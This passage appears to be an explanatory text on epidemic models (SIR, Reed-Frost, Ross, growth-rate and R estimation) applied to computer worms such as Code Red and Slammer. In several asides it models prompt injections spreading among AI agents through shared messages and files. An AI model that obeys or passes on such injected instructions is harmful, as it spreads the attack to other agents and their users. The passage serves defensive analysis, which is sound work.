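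The fit looks good, and the graph of it became the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology, according to *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay* (Bacaër, 2012). But plague returned to Bombay in the same season every year from 1897 until at least 1911. *On the seasonal prevalence of plague in India*, a report from the plague commission, describes epidemics that began in January, peaked in March and ended by mid-May. The 1906 epidemic ran a few weeks late. Bacaër concludes that the season drove the epidemic, so it is a poor example of an epidemic that ended because too few susceptible people were left.

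The constants are also implausible. If the outbreak started from one case, the fitted curve implies an R0 of about 1.10, some 54,000 susceptible people in a city of nearly a million, and an infection that lasts less than two days. Dietz derives an R0 of 1.32 from the same curve, with 7,722 susceptible people and an infectious period of 5.6 days. Those values would give a peak of only about 285 deaths a week.

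Kermack and McKendrick knew that bubonic plague reaches people from rats through fleas, and they listed five assumptions about the rats, including that every susceptible rat was equally likely to catch it. They wrote that none of the five was strictly true and that nobody should infer the actual constants from the curve. They claimed only that constant rates were roughly consistent with the deaths. The seasonal record undermines even this claim, because a transmission rate that falls every spring produces the same rise and fall in deaths.

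Dietz prefers to fit the model to pneumonic plague in Harbin in 1910 and 1911, which did spread from person to person. The fit gives an R0 of 2.00 and an infectious period of 11 days. Dietz considers that period realistic if it includes the time before patients become contagious. But the solution Dietz prints is the small-epidemic formula, which is inaccurate at an R0 of 2, so both figures may be substantially wrong.

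### Reed-Frost: the same outbreak with chance

The SIR equations always give the same outbreak from the same start, so they don't suit a household or a small team, where chance has a large effect. From 1925, Lowell Reed and Wade Hampton Frost taught a model that includes chance at Johns Hopkins University. The model divides time into generations. In each generation, every infected host infects each susceptible host with probability p, independently of the others, and then becomes immune.

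A susceptible host avoids infection by all C infected hosts with probability q^C, where q = 1 − p, so an average of S·(1 − q^C) of the S susceptible hosts become infected. This avoids the logistic map's double counting.

If three AI agents all exchange messages and one is infected, both of the others escape infection with probability q·q. The first agent may instead infect just one of them, which can be either, and that agent may or may not infect the last. Or the first agent may infect both at once. The table gives the probability of each outcome and compares them with measles in 416 households in Providence, Rhode Island, each with one person ill and two susceptible. "1, 1, 1" means one new case in each of three generations.

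| New cases by generation | Probability | If p = 0.5 | Households expected | Households observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q² | 25% | 51 | 51 |
| 1, 1 | 2·p·q² | 25% | 67 | 67 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2·p²·q | 25% | 123 | 36 |
| 1, 2 | p² | 25% | 175 | 262 |

With p = 0.5, the four outcomes are equally likely, and 2.25 agents end up infected on average. Applying the formula for the average to each generation in turn, and allowing fractional numbers of infected agents, gives 2.7.

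With a p of about 0.65, the model matches the final household totals almost perfectly. All three people caught measles in 298 households, exactly as many as the model predicts. But in these households, both susceptible people fell ill together far more often than the model predicts. Dietz points out that one reason could be that p varied between households. Later researchers let p vary and got a much better fit.

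The model worked less well for larger groups. In 1952 Helen Abbey tested it on some 20 epidemics at English naval and boarding schools. It failed almost every time when she used the reported number of susceptible pupils. It fitted better when she estimated that number from the outbreak itself, but the estimate usually equalled the number of pupils who had fallen ill. Dietz suspects that these schools were too large for pupils to mix uniformly.

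Two infections with the same R0 can also differ in how often they take hold. In a large population with R0 = 2, an outbreak that starts from one host dies out early 20% of the time under Reed-Frost rules and 50% of the time under the SIR model's constant recovery rate.

### Ross: an infection that needs a carrier

Malaria passes from people to mosquitoes and back. Ronald Ross, a British doctor, showed in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit the parasite, and he argued for controlling malaria by killing their larvae. After a large trial failed at Mian-Mir, in British India, Ross turned to mathematics to work out what such a campaign should achieve. In *The Prevention of Malaria*, Ross (1910) argued that the number of mosquitoes mattered as much as the parasite's biology, since malaria could be "widely propagated only by many mosquitos".

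Ross published a first model in 1908, after a visit to Mauritius. A colleague called Waite analysed it and got slightly different numbers, because the two had chosen different time steps, according to Smith, Battle and colleagues (2012), in *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control*. Ross disliked the discrepancy and wrote a second version in continuous time, published in 1911. If h is the infected fraction of people and v the infected fraction of mosquitoes, it amounts to

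dh/dt = b1·v·(1 − h) − g1·h

dv/dt = b2·h·(1 − v) − g2·v

In the Ross model, people catch malaria only from mosquitoes, and mosquitoes only from people. The rate b1 is how fast a susceptible person would catch malaria if every mosquito were infected, and b2 is how fast a susceptible mosquito would catch it if every person were. People recover at rate g1 and can then catch malaria again. Mosquitoes die at rate g2, and uninfected ones replace them. The two populations mix homogeneously, meaning that every mosquito is equally likely to bite every person.

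To see when malaria can persist, suppose that neither fraction is changing. The two equations then have one solution besides zero:

h = (b1·b2 − g1·g2)/(b2·(b1 + g1))

v = (b1·b2 − g1·g2)/(b1·(b2 + g2))

Both are positive only if b1·b2 is greater than g1·g2. This threshold also determines whether a few cases can grow into an epidemic. An infected person infects mosquitoes for an average time of 1/g1, and each of those mosquitoes infects people for an average time of 1/g2. Multiplying the average number of infections in each stage gives b1·b2/(g1·g2) new infected people for each original one.

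b1 is proportional to the number of mosquitoes per person, because twice as many mosquitoes means twice as many bites. In an invented example, each mosquito bites a person once every five days, and a quarter of bites transmit the parasite in either direction. People stay infected for 50 days, and mosquitoes live for 10. This makes b2 0.05 per day and b1 0.05 times the number of mosquitoes per person.

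| Mosquitoes per person | b1·b2/(g1·g2) | People infected | Mosquitoes infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0% | 0% |

Ross's main conclusion is that malaria dies out below a critical density of mosquitoes, so a campaign does not have to kill them all. The model also shows why a partial campaign can achieve less than expected. In 1902, before building any model, Ross guessed that halving the mosquitoes might cut the number of infected people to a quarter. In the example, going from four mosquitoes per person to two cuts that number by less than a third, while going from two to one cuts it by almost three quarters.

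Smith explains in *Ross's a priori Pathometry* that Ross's equations leave out immunity, treatment, travel and seasons. They also ignore the time the parasite needs to develop inside a mosquito before the mosquito can infect anyone. George Macdonald, who developed the theory further in the 1950s, showed that this delay makes the mosquito's lifespan especially important, because many infected mosquitoes die before they become infectious. If development takes 10 days and mosquitoes live for an average of 10 days, only 37% survive long enough to become infectious. Halving the number of mosquitoes then halves transmission, but halving their lifespan cuts it to less than a fifth. Macdonald used this argument to justify spraying houses with DDT, which kills adult mosquitoes. For AI agents that catch an injection from shared files, the equivalent of a carrier's lifespan is how long an infected file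 stays where other agents will read it.

Kermack and McKendrick extended their theory to infections spread by a carrier. They found that the epidemic threshold depends on the product of the human and carrier densities, so an epidemic is possible with few people if there are enough carriers, and vice versa. Ross's threshold depends on the number of mosquitoes per person, so adding people makes an epidemic less likely. The thresholds differ because Ross assumed that each mosquito bites at a fixed rate regardless of how many people there are, while contacts in Kermack and McKendrick's theory rise with both densities.

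### Happenings, and two definitions of R0

Ross treated malaria as one case of a general theory of "happenings". The happenings rate, now called the force of infection, is the rate at which unaffected members of a population become affected. Ross expanded the theory in three papers and wrote the last two with Hilda Hudson, including *An Application of the Theory of Probabilities* (Ross and Hudson, 1917). Kermack and McKendrick later continued work on the problem.

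The happenings rate is β·i in the SIR model and b1·v for people in the malaria model, so in both it rises with the number already infected. When people fall ill from a poisoned well, the rate depends only on the water. But a constant rate can also produce a plateau. If people fall ill at a constant rate f and recover at rate g without becoming immune, prevalence settles at f/(f + g). A steady level of infected machines therefore does not prove that they are infecting one another.

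R0 has two definitions for infections with carriers, so published values need careful reading. Li, Blakeley and Smith? (2011), in *The Failure of R0*, imagine a person who infects two mosquitoes, each of which infects three people. R0 is 6 if counted from person to person. The widely used next-generation matrix counts each transmission as its own generation and gives the square root of 6, about 2.4. In Ross's model, the corresponding values are b1·b2/(g1·g2) and its square root.

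Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but confusing them can make a control plan fall short. If the person-to-person figure is 6, a campaign must remove more than five sixths (83%) of the mosquitoes. Someone who mistakenly used the square root, about 2.4, would expect 59% to be enough. R0 here always means the host-to-host count, without the square root.

### Choosing a model

The table lists what each model assumes about hosts, carriers and recovery, with a software case that would match if mixing were homogeneous.

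| Model | Hosts | Carrier | Recovery | Outcome | Software case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | One large population | None | None | Infects every host | A worm that spreads before anyone starts cleaning |
| SIS | One large population | None | Susceptible again | Plateau at 1 − 1/R0, or dies out | Machines that owners restart but do not patch |
| SIR | One large population | None | Immune | One wave, which misses some hosts | Machines that owners clean and patch together |
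| Reed-Frost | One small group | None | Immune after one generation | Varies from run to run | A few agents in one conversation, each fixed after passing the injection on once |
| Ross | Large population | A second large population | Hosts become susceptible again, and clean carriers replace infected ones | Plateau if b1·b2 exceeds g1·g2, otherwise dies out | Agents that read and write shared files, with memory wipes but no lasting fix |
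| Kermack and McKendrick with a carrier | Large population | A second large population | Immune in both | One wave if the product of densities is high enough | Agents and shared files, with a lasting fix for both |

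## Estimating growth and forecasting the peak from early counts

The calculations so far started from known rates of transmission and recovery. In a real incident, a security team has only a few days of counts, which are usually enough for a rough estimate of the growth rate r. Estimating R also requires data on generation intervals, and the peak is almost impossible to forecast until it is close.

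### From counts to a growth rate

Suppose a team finds 5, 8, 9, 17, 22, 31 and 52 newly infected machines on seven consecutive days. These invented counts give a growth rate in four steps:

1. Date each infection by when it happened, not by when someone reported it, and use new infections instead of the cumulative count. An error in one cumulative total carries over to all later ones, so the curve looks smoother than the data and r seems more certain than it is.
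2. Plot the counts on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal multiples. Exponential growth is then a straight line with slope r.
3. Fit a line to the natural logarithms of the counts. Here the slope is 0.38 per day, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.43.
4. Divide ln 2 by r to get the doubling time. It is 1.8 days, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.1.

A simple line fit weights the counts of 5 and 52 equally, although chance typically shifts a count of 5 by about 45% and a count of 52 by only 14%. Poisson regression accounts for this difference and is the better choice when counts are small. Even a modest error in r soon leads to a large error in the forecast. Ten more days of growth multiply daily infections by 27 if r is 0.33 and by 74 if it is 0.43.

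A logarithmic plot also gives a fairer picture of how well a response worked. Jahedi and Yorke (2020), in *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest*, simulated an outbreak in which people cut their contacts for several weeks and then went back to normal. The policy looked like a great success on an ordinary scale, but a logarithmic scale showed that it had only delayed the same outbreak by five weeks.

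### From the growth rate to R

If a host infected T days ago causes a new infection today, it caught its own infection when incidence was lower by a factor of e^(−rT). Adding up today's infections over all such hosts gives

1/R = the average of e^(−rT) over all generation intervals T

Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, used this relation to show how to choose among the several formulas epidemiologists had for calculating R from r for a new infection. They found that the formulas differ only in the distribution of generation intervals that each assumes.

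If the intervals are exponentially distributed with mean T, as in the SIR model, R = 1 + rT. If every interval is exactly T, R = e^(rT), the highest possible value for a given r and T. Gamma distributions, whose spread is adjustable, cover the cases in between, and *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the corresponding formula for R. The table applies these formulas to an infection that doubles every day and has a mean interval of three days.

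| Standard deviation of the interval | R | Share of transmission to block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (exponential) | 3.1 | 68% |
| 1.5 days | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.75 days | 7.1 | 86% |
| 0 (fixed) | 8.0 | 88% |

With fixed intervals, each host causes all its infections three days after its own. Incidence has grown eightfold by then, so each host must infect eight others. When intervals vary, some infections come early and start multiplying sooner, so a smaller R produces the same growth. A worm that attacks steadily from each machine, with the same chance of removal every hour, has exponentially distributed intervals. An AI agent that passes on an injection only when a scheduled job runs has nearly fixed ones. Even if both produced the same early counts, defenders would have to block about two thirds of transmission to stop the worm and seven eighths to stop the injection.

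The choice of interval distribution matters less for slower infections. For the 1918 influenza in American cities, Wallinga and Lipsitch used a growth rate of 0.20 per day and intervals with a mean of 2.85 days and a standard deviation of 0.93 days. R was 1.57 with exponential intervals, 1.77 with fixed ones and 1.73 with the distribution observed in Japanese households. As a rule of thumb, the fixed-interval formula overstates R by less than 5% if the standard deviation is under 46% of the doubling time, or under 11 hours for an infection that doubles daily.

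An error in the mean generation interval similarly distorts the estimate of R. In May 2021 the Delta variant of the COVID-19 virus was growing in Britain while Alpha was declining. Dagpunar, in *RSS Discussion Contribution to Special topic on R Session 1*, applied six published estimates of the interval to the same data and got values of R for Delta ranging from 1.17 to 1.51. Alpha's R was between 0.70 and 0.82. The choice of interval cannot change which variant is growing, because R is above 1 whenever the growth rate r is positive.

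Intervals measured during an outbreak can be misleadingly short. *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis* (2007) proves that the mean interval shrinks as the infection becomes common, because when several infected hosts can reach the same susceptible one, only the fastest infects it. Tracing new infections back to their sources during rapid growth also favours short intervals, because most infected hosts caught the infection only recently. If infections double daily and the true intervals are exponentially distributed with a mean of three days, the traced intervals average just under one day. Using that average would give an R of 1.7 instead of 3.1.

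A forecast for the next few days needs only the growth rate r, so it can avoid the assumptions used to convert r to the reproduction number R. Deciding how much transmission to block still requires R. Where groups of hosts differ in their contacts, the conversion also depends on which groups contact each other, according to *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*.

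Once growth is no longer exponential, a modeller can estimate R each day by dividing that day's new infections by a weighted average of earlier days' infections, with the generation-interval distribution as the weights. At the boarding school, half the intervals were one day and half were two. There were 4 new infections on day 4, 5 on day 5 and 4 on day 6, so the estimated R for day 6 was 4/4.5, or 0.89. The true value that morning was 0.97.

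### Why the peak stays hidden

When a logistic outbreak has reached 5% of its ceiling, its total is 5% below the exponential curve and its new infections are 10% below. Ordinary reporting noise is larger than these gaps, as the daily swings in Austria's first wave show. The table shows three outbreaks that begin with eight infected machines and double daily at first.

| Ceiling | Total on day 6 | Day of peak | New infections per day at the peak |
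|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 487 | 10.3 | 1,700 |
| 20,000 | 499 | 11.3 | 3,500 |
| 100,000 | 509 | 13.6 | 17,300 |

On day 6 the totals are within 5% of one another, but the peaks differ tenfold in size. A team that doesn't know how many machines are vulnerable can't estimate the ceiling from the curve until growth has visibly slowed, and by then the peak is near.

The ceiling can remain uncertain even after the peak. *Discrete Gompertz and Generalized Logistic models for early monitoring* (2022) fitted two growth curves to the same 35 days of COVID-19 counts from Cuba. Both curves had already passed their peaks, and both forecast the next 20 days well, but one levelled off at 1,826 cases and the other at 2,447, about a third higher.

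In *On the use of growth models to understand epidemic outbreaks*, Tovissodé, Lokonon and Glèlè Kakaï (2020) tried to forecast the peak of Italy's first COVID-19 wave from its first two weeks of data. Their model predicted a peak of 3,794 new cases a day on day 43 (95% confidence interval 39 to 48). Reported cases peaked at 6,248 on day 29. With a third week of data, the model predicted a peak on day 39 (interval 37 to 41), still ten days too late.

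Such intervals account for scatter around the chosen curve but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong. The Italian fits also put the final total at about 260,120 cases, with a margin of error below 1%, whether they used two weeks of data or three. Two weeks of counts cannot determine a final total that precisely. The fitting program probably stayed close to the starting value the modellers had chosen, in which case the data did not determine the total.

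### India's first phase

Pal and Bhattacharjee forecast that India's Phase 1, the single wave their model covers, would end in mid-March 2021 with 12.5 ± 0.7 million symptomatic cases. They used Austria's epidemic as a "universal curve" for India rather than fitting a ceiling to India's data. The curve plots Austria's case total as a share of its final value, against time as a multiple of the time taken to reach half that value. They put India's half-way point in the last week of September 2020.

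By 15 March 2021 India had recorded 11,385,339 cases, according to the Haryana Government's *Daily Bulletin of COVID 19* (2021). That is 9% below the central forecast and 0.4 million below the bottom of its range. Recorded cases include some people without symptoms, so a like-for-like comparison would probably show a slightly larger error.

The date was off by only a few weeks. Phase 1 ends when daily cases start to rise again. OrissaPOST's *India's COVID-19 cases surpass 1.11 crore; death toll reaches 1,57,157* (2021) reported that active cases had already been rising for five days by 1 March. Money9's *India records 24,492 new COVID-19 cases, 131 deaths* (2021) reported on 16 March that daily cases had been above 20,000 for six days in a row.

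The total did enter the forecast range soon afterward. Figures in *Press Briefing* (2021), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, add up to 12.69 million cases by 6 April. But that does not make the forecast correct, because the extra cases came from the next wave, which added 1.3 million in 22 days, or about 59,000 a day.

Much of the forecast total also consisted of cases that had already happened. India passed six million cases on 28 September, by Money9's dates, and the third, fourth, fifth and sixth million had taken 16, 13, 11 and 12 days. Growth had therefore just stopped speeding up, as it does halfway up a logistic curve. Doubling the count on that day gives 12 million, which is closer to the recorded total than the model's 12.5 million. The model predicted about a fifth too many cases for the period after 28 September.

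A more basic objection is that there was no particular reason to expect Austria's curve to fit India. *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad* (2022) argues that epidemiology has no master model of the kind physics has, because the causes that drive one epidemic may be absent from the next. Austria's first wave probably slowed because of restrictions on contact, and India's would not necessarily slow in the same way. The same objection applies to forecasting a new worm's spread from the curve of an old one, since the two may exploit different flaws and meet different defenders.

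### The case for the simplest models

Despite these failures, Jahedi and Yorke argue for simpler models rather than more detailed ones. They call a model simple if its only parameter is the contact rate c, the number of infectious contacts each infected person makes in one generation. Their main model resembles a deterministic version of Reed-Frost.

They argue that c is probably uncertain by much more than 10%, so the smaller errors from simplifying hardly matter. A complex model also requires data on who infects whom, and under what conditions. These data are scarce, so two groups with the same complex model can reach different forecasts merely by guessing differently. Officials who have to choose between the forecasts may not be able to see why they differ. The review *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* also says that complexity makes undetected errors more likely.

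They also showed that a simple model can reveal a strange assumption in a complex one. They took four research groups' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in New York City and worked out the conditions under which their own model would reproduce each one. If the contact rate stayed fairly steady during the lockdown, the forecast from IHME, an American health research institute, implied about 1.6 infectious people for every susceptible one in the first week, which was 12 to 27 times the ratio implied by the other three.

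But their model could reproduce all four forecasts exactly because c could change every week. A model that flexible can match almost any curve, so a good match is no evidence that the model is right. Jahedi and Yorke also accept that simple models cannot assess contact tracing and have trouble with populations whose members differ widely.

The case for simple models is still strong for early counts, because seven data points can support only one or two parameters and any more mostly fit noise. In *COVID-19 Regional Waves and Spread Risk Assessment*, Ponciano, Chang and colleagues (2022) used the Richards model, a logistic curve with an extra exponent that controls how sharply growth slows. They warn that it tends to overfit, and they left out the first 65 days of Guatemala's epidemic because the counts fluctuated too much. Their method can describe a wave afterward, but a team that needs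 a forecast in the first week has only the kind of early data they excluded.

### Growth slower than exponential

One extra parameter can be worth having, because early growth is often slower than exponential. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, proposed the equation

dC/dt = r·C^p

where C is the cumulative count and p lies between 0 and 1. If p = 1, growth is exponential. If p = 0, the number of new infections per day is constant, as when an infection spreads along a ring of hosts from its two ends. An infection that spreads outward across a map from the edge of a growing patch has p = 0.5, because the edge grows with the square root of the area. New infections then rise along a straight line.

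When p is below 1, the growth rate is r·C^(p−1), which falls as cases accumulate. With p = 0.6, the doubling time becomes about 2.5 times longer for every tenfold rise in the total. On a logarithmic plot, the counts bend downward from the start. The slope of new infections plotted against the total so far, with both on logarithmic scales, gives an estimate of p.

Viboud and colleagues fitted the equation to 20 outbreaks, using roughly three to five generations of each. The average p was 0.61.

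| Outbreak | p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 0.98 | 0.91–1.0 |
| Smallpox, Khulna (Bangladesh), 1972 | 0.95 | 0.85–1.0 |
| Plague, Bombay, 1905–06 | 0.86 | 0.68–1.0 |
| Ebola, Guéckédou (Guinea), 2014 | 0.71 | 0.31–1.0 |
| Measles, London, 1948 | 0.51 | 0.47–0.55 |
| Ebola, Bomi (Liberia), 2014 | 0.14 | 0–0.37 |

The Ebola figures come from single districts. The West African epidemic as a whole had looked exponential, but earlier work by the same researchers found that it was made up of local outbreaks that grew more slowly and started at different times. Similarly, a security company that adds up infections across all its customers could see exponential growth even if no single customer's infections grow exponentially.

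A small departure from p = 1 is enough to spoil a forecast. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, simulated outbreaks with p = 0.96 and a generation of five days. They fitted exponential curves to the first three generations, and the forecasts for the next three soon went wrong. With their values and no chance variation, an outbreak that starts from one case on day 0 reaches 217 cases on day 15 and 18,000 on day 30. An exponential curve through the counts for days 0 and 15 predicts 47,000 on day 30. They also note that R declines toward 1 when growth is slower than exponential, so no single R describes the early phase.

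A low p can have several causes, which cannot be told apart from its value alone. Viboud and colleagues suggest uneven or clustered contacts, changes in behaviour and early control measures. Depletion of the susceptible population also lowers p. For a logistic outbreak in a homogeneously mixed population, the slope of the plot is (1 − 2i)/(1 − i), where i is the fraction of the ceiling reached. The slope is 0.95 at 5% of the ceiling and 0.75 at 20%. A low p is therefore evidence against homogeneous mixing only if nearly everyone is still susceptible, contact rates have not changed and detection has been steady.

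### Outbreaks that die out by chance

The chance that an infection with R0 above 1 dies out early depends on how evenly hosts contribute to transmission, which the *dispersion* κ measures. If every host is expected to cause the same number of infections, the actual numbers follow a Poisson distribution and κ is infinite. When κ is small, a few hosts cause most infections and many cause none.

Let x be the probability that an outbreak from one seed dies out. If the seed infects n others, all n of their chains must die out too, which has probability x^n. Averaging over n with a negative binomial distribution, the usual choice for uneven transmission, gives

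x = (1 + R0·(1 − x)/κ)^(−κ)

In the Poisson case this becomes x = exp(−R0·(1 − x)), which is the final-size equation with x in place of 1 − z. The table shows the results for R0 = 2.

| Transmission | Hosts that infect nobody | Dies out from one seed | Dies out from five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14% | 20% | 0.03% |
| κ = 1 | 33% | 50% | 3% |
| κ = 0.3 | 54% | 74% | 22% |

The SIR model's constant recovery rate gives a dispersion parameter of κ = 1. Contact tracing data show that human diseases often spread very unevenly. Modellers have to measure κ separately for each kind of software, including AI agents.

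If κ is 0.3, three releases in a row will all die out 40% of the time, even though R0 is 2, so a few failed outbreaks are weak evidence that an infection cannot spread. Looking only at outbreaks that grew large enough for someone to notice leads to the opposite mistake, overestimating how fast the infection spreads. Averaged over all starts, generation n contains 2^n new infections, nearly all of them in the outbreaks that survive. With κ = 0.3 only 26% survive, so after the first few generations the survivors average almost four times 2^n new infections, as if they had started about two generations earlier.

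Fitting the growth rate r from the first case onward gives an estimate that is too high, because it includes this early luck. Starting the fit once several dozen hosts are infected at the same time is safer, since chance then has less influence. Incident databases have the same bias because they include few of the outbreaks that died out early.

### Errors that imitate growth

Missing most infections biases the estimate of r only if the share missed changes over time. In New York City, antibody surveys suggested that fewer than 9% of infections had become confirmed cases by May 2020, according to Jahedi and Yorke. If that share had been constant, the doubling time estimated from confirmed cases would still have been right, but any estimate of the final total would have been far too low.

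Italy carried out about 3,762 tests a day in the first three weeks of its epidemic and 21,248 a day in the next three. Tovissodé and colleagues suggest that this increase helps explain their late forecast. If reported cases had risen in proportion to tests, they would have doubled every 8.4 days even with a constant number of infections.

| Error | Effect on the curve | How it shows in security logs | Remedy |
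|---|---|---|---|
| Rising detection | Steady infections look like growth | Alerts jump at many sites when a new detection rule goes live, and many of the infections are weeks old | Date infections from traces on the machine, and compare only machines monitored throughout |
| Delayed reports | The latest days look too low, and a backlog then looks like a surge | Laptops that were offline all weekend report on Monday | Leave out the latest days or correct them for the usual delay |
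| Duplicate counts | One infection counts several times | One machine appears under two network addresses or in two security products | Count each machine once, when it is first infected |
| Changed definition | The count jumps without new infections | The team starts to include agents that hold an injection but cannot pass it on | Apply one definition to the whole period |

Duplicates are especially misleading when an infected machine sends an alert every day. If a worm infects ten more machines each day and nobody cleans them, the daily alerts go 10, 20, 30, 40, even though the number of new infections per day is constant. A team that reads those alerts as new infections is mistaking prevalence (how many machines are currently infected) for incidence (how many were infected that day).

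A seven-day average, as used in the Cuban study, removes weekly reporting patterns but lags about three days behind the daily counts. If an infection doubles every day, the average would show a slowdown about three doubling times late. Hourly counts of distinct machines, dated by first infection, avoid most of that delay.

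## Computer worms that scan for targets, with and without an AI model

IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White applied epidemic models to computer viruses in *Directed-graph epidemiological models of computer viruses* (1991). Viruses then hid in programs and spread when people copied those programs, often on floppy disks. People swapped disks mainly with colleagues and friends, so Kephart and White ran an SIS model on a network, with an arrow from each machine to the machines it passed programs to, instead of assuming homogeneous mixing. The virus died out below a critical infection rate, so even an imperfect defence could prevent an epidemic if it kept the rate under that threshold.

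Records of real incidents were consistent with this. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), a follow-up from IBM, used virus incidents in a large, stable sample of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses appeared, partly because many were below the threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which models of local software exchange could explain. Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, likewise found that even successful viruses spread far more slowly than the exponential growth some people had claimed.

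The early growth of a worm that scans the internet for targets can be very close to exponential, because its spread does not depend on who swaps disks with whom.

### Why random scanning gives homogeneous mixing

Code Red and Slammer, the two best-measured scanning worms, spread when internet addresses were 32-bit numbers, which allowed about 4.3 billion addresses. Both worms picked addresses at random and tried to infect whatever was there. This is almost exactly homogeneous mixing, because an infected machine in Ohio was as likely to probe a server in Seoul as one next door.

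Suppose V of the addresses belong to vulnerable hosts, and each infected host makes σ scans per second. Each scan has a V/2^32 chance of reaching a vulnerable host, so at the start each infected host causes new infections at the rate

r = σ·V/2^32

If nobody cleans any machines during the outbreak, the infected fraction of the vulnerable hosts follows the logistic equation with this growth rate.

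Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) derived the same equation in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* and called it the random constant spread model. They assumed that the number of vulnerable hosts is fixed, that every infected host scans at the same rate and that hosts stay infected. They also ignored patching, machines switched off at night and spread behind company firewalls.

The assumption of equal scan rates matters little for early growth, which depends only on the average scan rate. Infected hosts choose targets at random, so the hosts infected by a fast scanner are no more likely to be fast themselves than those infected by a slow one.

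In the earlier examples, a larger population only delayed the peak slightly. For a scanning worm, more vulnerable hosts also raise the growth rate, because a larger share of scans find a target. Starting from one infected host and scanning six times per second, a worm infects half of 359,000 vulnerable hosts in about 7 hours. With a tenth as many vulnerable hosts, it needs about 58 hours to infect half of them.

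Random scanning gives homogeneous mixing only if different copies try different addresses. The first version of Code Red, which appeared on 13 July 2001, had a bug that made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly retried addresses that earlier copies had already tried. Staniford and colleagues report that this version spread linearly and never infected many machines.

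### Code Red

The second version, released on 19 July, fixed the bug. Staniford and colleagues tracked its growth by the number of scans per hour arriving at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. They fitted a logistic curve with a growth rate of 1.8 per hour, which put the halfway point just before noon, US Central time. On that curve, 99% of vulnerable hosts would be infected by about 2:30 p.m. The worm stopped itself at 7 p.m., and the data show that growth had ended a few hours earlier, consistent with the curve.

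Scans were a better measure than the distinct addresses they came from, because the number of scans arriving at a site is proportional to the number of infected hosts at that moment, while each host takes a while to reach any particular site. At six scans per second, an infected host needs about three hours on average to hit a site with 65,536 addresses. During exponential growth at 1.8 per hour, such a site would have received scans from only about 15% of the infected hosts. A team that counts attacking machines from its own logs can therefore greatly underestimate the size of a fast outbreak.

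The fitted rate agrees with the scanning formula. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Code Red infected more than 359,000 hosts on 19 July. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by researchers who studied Slammer, gives Code Red's speed as about six scans per second. These figures give r = 6 × 359,000/2^32 per second, or 1.8 per hour. The match is suspiciously exact, because the scan rate may have been estimated from the same growth curve.

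Some infected machines had wrong clocks, which kept the worm alive until it became active again on 1 August. The new outbreak grew at only 0.7 per hour. Since the program was the same, Staniford and colleagues concluded that slightly under 40% of the vulnerable hosts remained, so owners had fixed most of them in 11 days. Here the growth rate measured how many machines were still open to attack, which would have been hard to survey directly.

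Later worms scanned the internet less evenly. Code Red II, released on 4 August, sent only one scan in eight to the internet at large and the rest to addresses numerically close to its own, so it could spread quickly inside a company's network once it got past the firewall. Staniford and colleagues did not fit a curve to it, because the model would have needed to include where vulnerable machines cluster.

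### Slammer, and what happens when bandwidth runs out

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It carried no destructive payload, but its traffic overloaded networks, disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. The first analysis, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), found that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within 10 minutes.

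The table applies the scanning formula to both worms.

| | Code Red, 19 July 2001 | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Infected hosts, at least | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| Scans per second per infected host | about 6 | about 4,000 |
| Growth rate from the formula | 1.8 per hour | 4.2 per minute |
| Doubling time from the formula | 23 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
| Doubling time in the Slammer papers | about 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |

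The formula comes close for Slammer, and an undercount of hosts can explain the remaining gap. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses but could not see them all, because a flaw in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever scanning the monitored networks. At 4,000 scans per second, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds requires about 88,000 vulnerable hosts. The flaw had little effect on the spread because, although each copy covered only part of the internet, the copies started from different points and together reached nearly all of it.

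Code Red's reported growth rate of 1.8 per hour implies a doubling time of 23 minutes, not the reported 37. One infected host takes 33 minutes on average to infect another, but the total doubles sooner because new hosts start infecting others before those 33 minutes are up. Confusing these two times could explain most of the difference. The first Slammer analysis appears to make the same mistake, since it equates 7 infections per minute with doubling every 8.5 seconds. At 7 per minute, infections would double every 5.9 seconds.

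Slammer was so fast because it sent each copy of itself in a single small packet and went on to the next address without waiting for a reply. Its speed was limited only by bandwidth, whereas Code Red had to open a connection and wait for a reply, so network delays slowed it down. The fastest host that Moore and colleagues observed directly made 26,000 scans per second.

That speed soon ended the exponential growth. After about three minutes, Slammer peaked at just over 55 million scans per second across the internet. Fewer than 14,000 hosts could have produced that rate at the early average of 4,000 scans per second each. With all 75,000 or more infected, the average host could send only about 730. Infected machines at the same site shared one connection, so each new one mostly took capacity from the others. Some networks failed completely under the load.

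The logistic equation assumes that twice as many infected hosts make twice as many scans. When the total is stuck at B scans per second, the number of infected hosts I instead follows

dI/dt = B·(V − I)/2^32

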